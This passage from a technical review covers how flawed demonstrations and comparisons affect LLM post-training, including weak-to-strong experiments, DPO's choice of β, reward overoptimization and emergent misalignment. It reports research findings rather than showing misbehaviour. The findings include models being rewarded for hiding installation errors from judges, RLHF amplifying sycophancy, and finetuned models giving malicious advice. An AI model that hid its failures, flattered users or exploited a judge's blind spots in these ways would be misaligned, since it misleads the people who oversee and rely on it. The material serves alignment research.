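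The result also depends on the SFT model that training starts from. With random flips and β at 1, the model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 30% to 48%, so it still prefers the wrong one. Yang and colleagues show that this happens whenever the SFT model's preference for the wrong answer exceeds the reward gap divided by β. They add that the DPO loss can fall throughout such a run, since it measures improvement over the SFT model. In the example, clean labels would make the model prefer the right answer at any β below 1.64, and random flips lower that limit to 0.89. If poor demonstrations had left the SFT model right only 5% of the time, the limit with flips would be 0.26. Flawed demonstrations therefore call for a small β, which is risky if the comparisons are systematically wrong.

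### Scattered and shared mistakes in demonstrations

With enough data, SFT gives a model whose probabilities match the mixture of answers in its demonstrations. If 40% of demonstrators answer a question correctly and 10% make each of six different mistakes, the model will be right 40% of the time when it samples its answer, but every time if it always gives the most probable one.

Developers can choose a point in between by setting the sampling temperature τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.25, the model in this example is right 98% of the time.

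Now suppose that 40% still answer correctly but 45% make the same mistake, and the rest are split among three other mistakes. The model is right 38% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, and never right if it always gives the most probable answer. The share of correct demonstrations is the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether any single mistake is more common than the right answer. Comparisons have to be right more often than demonstrations, because a judge who picks the right answer of two only 40% of the time teaches the model the wrong ranking.

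*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result. A model that reproduces the mixture of demonstrators exactly can't outperform the best one, since an average is never higher than its highest member. Lowering the temperature amounts to a vote among the demonstrators, which can beat all of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to less diverse data.

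The proof assumes unlimited data in which every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any given question. Real post-training data often contain only one demonstration per prompt, so any vote has to be across similar prompts, and the model has to treat those prompts as similar. The same problem arises in chess, where most positions are new after about 15 moves.

The assumption of independent mistakes is harder to defend. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held independent false beliefs about the rest. A small language model finetuned on their writing answered over 80% of questions about that world correctly. But Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know,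 since the experts on each topic then supply most of the text about it. That may happen on the internet, but it is less likely when contractors answer assigned prompts.

### Judges who see only part of the work

Even a perfectly reasonable judge can give misleading feedback if they can't see some of the model's work. For example, a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages the answer draws on. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such judges in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

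In their setup, the judge sees a partial record of what the model did, forms a belief about what really happened, and estimates how good the outcome was. The judge then compares two records with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those estimates. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the judge's estimate of the value, *J*_obs, when the developer wanted the true value, *J*. The difference between them is the average amount by which the judge overestimates the model's work, *E*⁺, minus the average amount by which the judge underestimates it, *E*⁻:

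$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Suppose the model that RLHF would ideally produce looks better to the judge than the truly best model but is actually worse. The judge's overestimation minus its underestimation is then larger for the RLHF model. Lang and colleagues prove that this model must therefore have higher overestimation than the truly best model, lower underestimation, or both. They call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Neither term requires any intention on the model's part.

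They illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if the agent hides it, and that not trying is worth 0. A judge who sees no message, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, will value the record at −0.6. Hiding the error therefore makes the outcome slightly worse but look much better to the judge. The judge would prefer the visible error only if they were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure.

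Training can also go wrong when the judge is suspicious. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the judge would rather not read. If the judge suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, training favours the long log. This is overjustification, because the agent accepts a worse outcome to avoid looking bad.

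Lang and colleagues also find that a training algorithm could sometimes correct for the judge's blind spots if it knew the judge's beliefs exactly. It could recover the true values from the judge's choices in the example with the long log, but not in the example with hidden errors. There, a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the judge's choices contain no information about how much worse it is to succeed with errors suppressed.

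The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record and that the judge doesn't know how the model tends to behave. It also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices. It doesn't predict how large the distortion will be.

### How a bias towards agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace one systematic error from the judges to the trained model. Let *A* be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the RLHF optimum, the change in the rate of agreement depends on each answer's reweighting factor, *e* to the power *r*/β:

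$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)$$

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average factor than correcting ones. If β is large, this happens when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If β is small, a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. For example, suppose all corrections have a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers then have the lower average reward, and a model that starts at 50% agreement falls to 45% when β is 2 but rises to 85% when β is 0.5.

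The rewards in turn come from comparisons, and only those between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can favour agreement as such. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer, average them over all such pairs, and prove that agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. It can be negative even if judges usually lean towards agreement, because a few blatant falsehoods that they reliably reject can outweigh a mild bias everywhere else. For example, if judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly below zero.

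This result assumes unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model, so the researchers also examined real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy, and the increase grew with the number of answers. On the remaining prompts, it reduced sycophancy. The theory predicts the direction of both changes, but the 30–40% figure comes from answers the model was instructed to write as agreements or corrections, and ordinary conversations may differ.

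One remedy that follows from the formula is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising, but applying it requires reliably detecting agreement during training. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers and ChatGPT's users did.

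### Assumptions that real raters break

The flip model assumes that a definite preference underlies every label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues instead that annotators' responses often express no genuine preference. If someone makes up a choice, there is no true label to recover, and a loss such as rDPO would restore a preference gap that never existed. The flip model has a different problem with the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, because it would treat their conflicting standards as error.

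A constant flip rate is also unrealistic. Xu and colleagues call it ungrounded to assume that mistakes don't depend on the content being judged. This assumption can lead to a serious underestimate of the data needed for hard tasks. Suppose that annotators err on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones, in equal numbers. The easy pairs need 1.2 times the usual data and the hard ones need 100 times as much, whereas a calculation based on the average error rate of 25% would give four times for both.

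Real judges also learn, whereas the judge in Lang and colleagues' model has fixed beliefs. A judge who discovers a hidden error will probably be more suspicious of the next empty log. That should make deceptive inflation less rewarding, but it may encourage overjustification. The model also assumes that judges choose rationally given what they believe. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they consider it optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

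## Experiments with flawed demonstrations

A model trained on flawed demonstrations may copy the flaws or average them out. In theory, the outcome depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic, but theory can't establish which kind real supervisors make or how readily a pretrained model learns them. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training strong models on weak models' answers and measuring how far the strong models outperform the weak ones.

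### Large models trained on small models' labels

Burns and colleagues established the design that later experiments followed in 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family that had not been post-trained. The largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The supervisors gave short answers instead of written solutions, on three kinds of task. The first was yes-or-no questions, which the researchers made from 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best first move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

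The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor and a correctly trained model that the student closes. It is zero if the student is no better than its supervisor, and one if the flawed labels did no harm.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, recovery could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

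For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. Burns and colleagues could not explain the difference. It matters a great deal which trend a new task follows, because people will not get better at supervising as quickly as models improve.

The poor result in reward modelling is especially discouraging because RLHF depends on that task. But the "correct" labels in that experiment were people's recorded preferences, which contain mistakes. The ceiling is therefore a model that agrees with annotators as often as possible, and some of the unrecovered performance may be a failure to learn the annotators' quirks.

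One way to narrow the gap between supervisor and student is bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Burns and colleagues found that this clearly helped in chess, where large gaps had been most harmful. In early tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

### Flawed written answers

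A yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one way, whereas a written solution can contain several mistakes, and two wrong solutions rarely match. Ye and colleagues extended the design to written answers using three datasets:

- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions. An answer counts as correct if the final number matches the answer key.
- BIRD contains questions about databases, which the model answers by writing a query in the language SQL. The researchers run each query to see whether it returns the right result.
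- SaferPaca mixes everyday instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse. GPT-4o judges whether the model's answer is better than a reference answer, and the score is the share of wins.

Ye and colleagues used Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. In each pair, they finetuned the smaller model, the supervisor, on correct demonstrations for some of the prompts. The supervisor then answered the remaining prompts, and they used its answers, including the mistakes, as SFT data for the larger model.

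The classifier that supplied the comparisons was trained to choose the correct demonstration over a worse answer, which the small model had generated partway through its own finetuning. This may have made the classifier less accurate at comparing the student's answers, because it was never trained on pairs in which a model had written both answers.

The charts in Ye and colleagues' paper put the students at roughly these levels after SFT on flawed demonstrations:

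| Task | Supervisor | Student | Student's score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2B | 7B | Just over a third correct |
| GSM8K | 7B | 70B | About two thirds correct |
| BIRD | 2B | 70B | About 40% correct |
| SaferPaca | 2B | 7B | About 60% wins |

In all four settings, the student did better than its supervisor but far worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations. In the first row, fewer than half of the 2B model's GSM8K solutions were correct, so a student can evidently learn something useful from demonstrations that are mostly wrong, at least when the wrong answers differ from one another. Ye and colleagues then tested whether comparisons could close the remaining gap, but DPO with unreliable comparisons did not close it.

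### When imitation removes mistakes and when it copies them

SFT trains a student to reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly, so it is surprising that the student ever surpasses the supervisor. With unlimited data and enough capacity, the student would match the supervisor and the PGR would be zero, so any improvement comes from the student's failure to fit the training labels.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, make this precise. They call the average discrepancy between student and supervisor the misfit, and prove an inequality of the form

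$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + \epsilon$$

Suppose the right answer to each of two similar questions is 0.6, and the supervisor answers 0.4 to one and 0.8 to the other. A student that treats the questions alike will learn the average, 0.6. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.04, the misfit between student and supervisor is also 0.04, and the student's error is zero. If the supervisor had answered 0.8 to both, the student would have learned 0.8. The misfit would then be zero, and the student's error would be 0.04, the same as the supervisor's.

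Because of the term ε, the inequality does not imply that all disagreement with the supervisor is good. ε is small when the student's answer is close to the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced such a student, and it can be large when the student departs from its supervisor for another reason. Xu and colleagues show in a linear regression example that a large enough student gets close to this average. They also suggest approximating the average by training on several supervisors' labels.

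Burns and colleagues found signs of both averaging and copying in real models. Their students often agreed with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, which indicates copying. Suppose a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student gives the same answer on 80%. Even if the student agreed on every question the supervisor got right, the other ten points of agreement would have to be shared mistakes, so the student would have copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

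Copying also increased as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the training data was complete. In the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels. A developer who has only the flawed labels would see the student's agreement with them improve and might keep training.

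Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. One explanation is that a small model's errors follow no pattern that a large model learns easily. In further experiments, Burns and colleagues varied the type of error and found that students recovered more when the errors were hard to imitate. This agrees with the averaging example above, since a student can average out only the errors it can't predict.

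They also tried to directly discourage copying with a confidence loss, a term added to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the two models were similar in size. This makes sense because favoring the student's answers over its supervisor's should help only if the student's are usually better.

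### What pretraining contributes

A student can learn the right pattern instead of the supervisor's mistakes only if it already represents that pattern in some form. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by repeating the experiment with students at different stages of pretraining. They used 154 intermediate versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, all published by the models' developers. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labelled pairs of replies by helpfulness or harmlessness.

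Students from the earliest stages of pretraining, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not beat their supervisors. Later students overtook their supervisors, and their accuracy kept improving for a while before it levelled off and fluctuated.

Yao and colleagues explain the plateau with a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining places the student fairly close to the right answer. As finetuning continues, their upper bound on its squared distance from that answer approaches

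$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here δ sets the size of each training step, *G* bounds the randomness of the steps, and μ measures how strongly the training loss pulls the student towards the right answer. The supervisor's bias, φ, is how far the flawed labels shift that pull on average. A developer can shrink the first part of the bound by taking smaller steps. The second part depends only on the bias and the pull, so more data from the same supervisor will not remove it. Halving the bias would cut this second part to a quarter.

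Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the pretrained model's internal activations. In one setting, how well the classifier could do this accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance between versions. The finding is less informative than it sounds, because they trained only a linear layer on top of each frozen student, so a student whose activations made the concept easy to read was almost bound to do well. Their language-model experiments also covered only reward modelling, and the amount of pretraining needed may differ for written mathematics or code.

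### Choosing which weak labels to trust

If some of a supervisor's labels are correct, a developer could try to train on only those. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small neural network that estimates whether each label is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer. The method relies on earlier evidence that these activations can contain information about an answer's correctness that is absent from the text.

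The network needs examples with known answers, but they can come from a different dataset. In the main experiment on general knowledge, it learned from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then scored the supervisor's answers on five other multiple-choice tests. The researchers finetuned the student on the answers with the highest scores. The table shows the students' average accuracy for two pairs of models, whose supervisors had accuracies of 43.1% (OLMo2-1B) and 52.6% (Qwen3-0.6B).

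| Student's training data | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels the supervisor was confident about | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Training on filtered labels helped the students almost as much as training on correct labels. Filtering accounted for most of the OLMo student's gain, whereas the Qwen student gained nearly as much from unfiltered labels. Labels from a supervisor that was right about half the time seem to have been enough for the Qwen student to learn what the task required, which fits the view that post-training mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. For both students, the supervisor's confidence was a poor basis for choosing labels.

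The first row also exposes a weakness of PGR, which can be high even when the student learns little from the flawed labels. The OLMo student was far better than its supervisor before any training. Unfiltered weak labels raised its score by 0.9 points, 12% of the 7.4 points it gained from correct labels. But its PGR was 83%, because PGR measures improvement from the supervisor's score rather than from the student's own starting score. Burns and colleagues' high PGRs on language tasks may partly reflect what their models could already do, because the largest ones could do many of these tasks nearly as well from five correct examples in the prompt as after finetuning.

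Filtering was less precise on harder material. Of the labels that the trust function kept, 98% were correct for general knowledge, but 69% were correct when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the function on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to a harder set. The students still benefited in that experiment, which used reinforcement learning instead of SFT. A 4-billion-parameter student's score rose from 10.9% to 19.6% with unfiltered labels, 22.0% with filtered labels and 22.9% with correct labels, although its supervisor scored 4.3%.

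The method also worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer therefore needs a similar task with an answer key. Mathematics has plenty of easier problems with known answers, but it's harder to think of a suitable task for open-ended research proposals. Filtering has another drawback when the supervisor is right mainly on easy problems, because the student then trains mostly on those and has to generalize to the hard ones.

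### Wrong demonstrations that change behaviour elsewhere

In all these experiments, the student is tested on the task it was trained for, but wrong demonstrations can also affect unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that finetuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions that weren't about code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

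Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on ordinary bad advice also makes a model misaligned on unrelated prompts. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then finetuned GPT-4o on one type of answer at a time and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

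Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, and training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain some of that difference, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent. Even so, reviewers shouldn't expect to prevent misalignment by removing only glaring errors from a dataset.

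To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after finetuning. A pattern of activity associated with toxic characters had become stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the finetuned models behave better. One interpretation is that the simplest way for a model to produce many wrong answers is to imitate a character who would give them.

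The share of wrong data matters, but researchers have tested it in ways that are hard to compare. The highest rates of misaligned answers come from training on datasets in which every answer is wrong. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before finetuning, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after finetuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The effect was strongest on questions about safety and harm, which most resembled the training data.

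Diluting the wrong data weakens the effect considerably. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models finetuned on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points). Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones and also found that the effect depended on the share of wrong answers. These results don't establish a single threshold, because the models, topics and scoring methods differ. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) varies the proportion of wrong data in coding, finance, health and law, and notes that developers have had little empirical guidance on this question.

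Most of this research is also about answers that are wrong on purpose. A contractor who miscalculates a tip leaves different traces in the text from a model instructed to give harmful advice. Wang and colleagues also finetuned models on human-written data, and the models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. This suggests that honest mistakes are much less likely to cause broad misalignment. But Ye and colleagues measured only accuracy and win rates, so it remains unknown whether training on mostly wrong solutions changed their student models' behaviour in other ways.

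The damage also seems easy to repair when a developer knows about it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, finetuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

### How well small models stand in for people

Students have surpassed weak supervisors across many models and tasks, but how much they would gain from human supervisors is far less certain. If students recover most when errors are hard to imitate, experiments with small models as supervisors probably overestimate how much students would recover under human supervision, because students have seen human mistakes in pretraining and can imitate them more easily.

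The small supervisors also had an advantage that people may lack, because both Burns and colleagues and Ye and colleagues first finetuned them on correct answers. Their errors therefore came from limited ability, not from a wrong idea of what a good answer looks like. Contractors who get clear instructions and good examples are in a similar position. But nobody can train a supervisor on correct answers to a problem that no one has solved, and a supervisor without such training might misunderstand the task in a consistent way.

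The student may also have seen similar questions and answers in pretraining, in which case flawed demonstrations only have to elicit what it has already learned. Yao and colleagues show that pretraining is necessary in their setting, but their experiment can't distinguish whether the student learned a general concept of helpfulness or was directly exposed to similar examples.

Burns and colleagues tested a case without such exposure in image recognition. They used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a newer student model that had been pretrained on images without any labels. The student classified images substantially better than AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen explicit answers in pretraining. However, image recognition is a fairly easy test, because objects that people can recognise tend to form visibly distinct groups. The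 steps of a valid proof may not differ as clearly from those of an invalid one.

Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check, in which third-graders supervise the strongest models on tasks that adults can mark. The children's mistakes would be human and would come from a real lack of ability, and the researchers would still know the correct answers.

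## Experiments in which flawed comparisons stop helping

Students trained on flawed demonstrations usually outperform their supervisors, but further training on flawed comparisons can fail to improve a student or make it worse. The simplest way to find out when this happens is to flip a known share of reliable comparisons.

### Flipping labels at a known rate

Gao and colleagues did this for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation. The student was T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model they had already finetuned on demonstrations. Instead of human judges, they used a gold reward model, whose scores the experimenters treat as the truth. This was T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences for each task. The student generated eight answers to every prompt, the researchers grouped them into four random pairs, and the gold model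 picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then made 5% to 50% of these choices wrong and trained the student on them with DPO.

They introduced the errors in three ways:

- Random errors flip every choice with the same probability.
- Stochastic errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, so most of them fall on pairs with similar scores.
- Gaussian errors come from adding a random number to each answer's score before comparing, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

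The researchers measured how often the gold model rated the trained student's answer above the SFT model's. When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, since the student won more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, training made the model worse, probably because DPO still changes the model to fit them, and arbitrary changes to a working model tend to harm it.

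The steepening curve fits the theory of random flips, in which an error rate of ε multiplies the preference in the labels by 1−2ε. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining preference, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half.

All three kinds of error did about the same harm when they occurred at the same rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three makes the judge favour a particular kind of bad answer, such as a confident one, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic errors.

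Gao and colleagues also tried remedies. Increasing β generally didn't help and sometimes made the summaries worse. This also fits the theory, because random flips already weaken the preference and a larger β weakens its effect further. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was clearly harmful.

Discarding doubtful pairs worked better. The researchers kept only pairs whose gold scores were far apart. At a suitable threshold, this improved the student at every rate of stochastic or Gaussian error, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A developer wouldn't have the gold scores and would need another way to estimate how clear-cut each pair is.

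### Overoptimization

Training on comparisons can go wrong even if every comparison is correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, established this using a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers without error, and other reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers optimized a language model against the learned scores, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The learned reward models had seen only a limited number of comparisons and were wrong about some answers, and optimization favoured the answers they overrated.

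The gain in gold score followed a simple formula. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it disappears, whatever the constants are. In terms of KL divergence, a model that has gone 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

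Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared only two sizes of language model and found that the larger one gained less from optimization and overoptimized about as much as the smaller one. They also found that a KL penalty, which can limit how far the model moves, didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality and found that the same formula fitted DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Larger models do seem to overoptimize less. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of this literature, a model with 6.9 billion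 parameters overoptimized less than one with a billion.

In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model on fresh data over several rounds also helped. Overoptimization shrank from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, though it limited flexibility.

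Adding comparisons improves results surprisingly slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used the learned reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 ready-made answers, a simple form of optimization that involves no language model training, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of candidates. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset had 500 times as many comparisons as their smallest (300,000 versus 600), which raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%.

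Aouad and colleagues also derive this law mathematically. In their model, the KL divergence a developer can use grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing beyond that brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They repeated the experiment with labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the law still fitted well even though 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold ranking. However, those errors were independent, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to later work.

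### DPO with a weak judge

In all these experiments, the judge is either correct or wrong at random, and the student starts from reasonable demonstrations. Ye and colleagues instead made both stages of training unreliable. They trained students with SFT on a smaller model's solutions, then with DPO, using a classifier built on that smaller model as the judge.

The judge had learned to choose correct demonstrations over answers from ten partly trained versions of the small model. On SaferPaca, the mix of ordinary and unsafe requests, the researchers balanced refusals and compliant answers so that the judge wouldn't simply learn to prefer one or the other. The judge may still have learned, in part, to recognize the style of the reference solutions, which would make its errors on the student's answers systematic.

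In each round of DPO, the student wrote six answers to every prompt, which made three pairs. The judge chose one answer from each pair, and the researchers kept the 15% of choices it was most confident in. The student then trained on those choices and wrote new answers for the next round.

DPO barely helped. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7B student with a 2B supervisor answered just over a third of the problems correctly after SFT alone. Its accuracy changed little after one round of DPO, to 35.9%, and then fell slightly with each further round, to 35.2%, 34.6% and 34.1%. In the three other settings, which included a 70B student and the database and SaferPaca tasks, DPO also brought little or no gain and sometimes a loss.

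The researchers then used DPO to train the same GSM8K student on oracle comparisons, which always pick the better answer by checking the answer key. The student improved, so it could still learn from good comparisons despite its flawed demonstrations. DPO with oracle comparisons also improved a student whose demonstrations had been filtered to keep only correct ones. Ye and colleagues report no run that combines good demonstrations with the weak judge, so it isn't clear whether the weak judge's comparisons would also have failed to improve a better student.

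### Why the choice of β became a dilemma

To see what was going wrong, Ye and colleagues varied β, which sets how strongly DPO keeps the student close to its starting point. They did this with the weak judge's comparisons, with oracle comparisons, and with an even mixture of the two.

With oracle comparisons, smaller values of β consistently gave better results, and students that moved further from the SFT model gained more. As the comparisons got worse, small values of β became harmful. With the weak judge, DPO improved the student slightly, and only within a narrow range of fairly large β values.

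Their explanation is that the two kinds of flawed data require opposite values of β. A student that has learned wrong solutions from its demonstrations has to change a lot, which requires a small β. But unreliable comparisons quickly lead to overoptimization, and a β large enough to prevent that keeps the student close to the flawed model it started as.

The two-answer formula for the RLHF optimum illustrates the trade-off. In this formula, training adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds of the right answer. Suppose a student solves a third of some kind of problem, and the judge favours the right answer on half of these problems and the wrong answer on the other half, by a reward gap of 0.5 in each case.

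| | Student at the start | β = 2 | β = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge favours right answers | 33% | 39% | 80% |
| Judge favours wrong answers | 33% | 28% | 6% |
| Average | 33% | 34% | 43% |

The large β does almost nothing on average, as Ye and colleagues found. But the small β still gives a better result, because a student that is usually wrong has more to gain than to lose. The judge's errors on half the problems therefore do not by themselves explain why small values did harm in the experiment. However, the formula covers only two answers, and a real student can be wrong in thousands of ways. If the judge overrates even one wrong answer, a small β lets training concentrate on it. This overoptimization could make the student worse even if the judge is right about most pairs.

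These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger β did not protect against noisy labels. The type of error may explain the difference. A larger β only weakens the remaining signal when errors are random, but it limits the damage when a judge consistently favours wrong answers. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and ranges of β, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

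### Losses and filters designed for noisy labels

Researchers have proposed several versions of the DPO loss for noisy preferences, and Ye and colleagues tried three of them on GSM8K. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. The other two, cDPO and rDPO, assume that some preference labels were flipped at random. The table gives the student's accuracy after each round.

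| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

None of these losses produced lasting progress. The differences between them are small, but their order is consistent with systematic errors by the judge. Since rDPO makes larger updates than ordinary DPO, it should do worst when the errors all point in the same direction. The more conservative cDPO lost the least. Ye and colleagues also suspect that systematic errors caused these losses to fail, and say the flawed demonstrations may have contributed.

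Filtering by the judge's confidence mattered more than the choice of loss. After one round, the student's accuracy was 36% with the most confident 15% of comparisons and 32% with all of them, which was lower than its accuracy after SFT. But every run with the weak judge already used this filter, so the disappointing DPO results above include its benefit. Filtering by confidence also can't remove the errors a judge is confident about, which may include its most consistent ones.

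Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might not apply to PPO with a separate reward model. Overoptimization follows a similar course in both methods, which makes a completely different outcome less likely. However, a reward model can score new answers throughout training, while each round of DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. The evidence is also narrow, because they tested the oracle comparisons and the alternative losses only on school mathematics, and their models date from 2023 and 2024. Developers now usually use automatic checks to train models on such problems, so GSM8K serves here only as a stand-in for tasks that have no answer key.

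### Corrections for errors that depend on the answer

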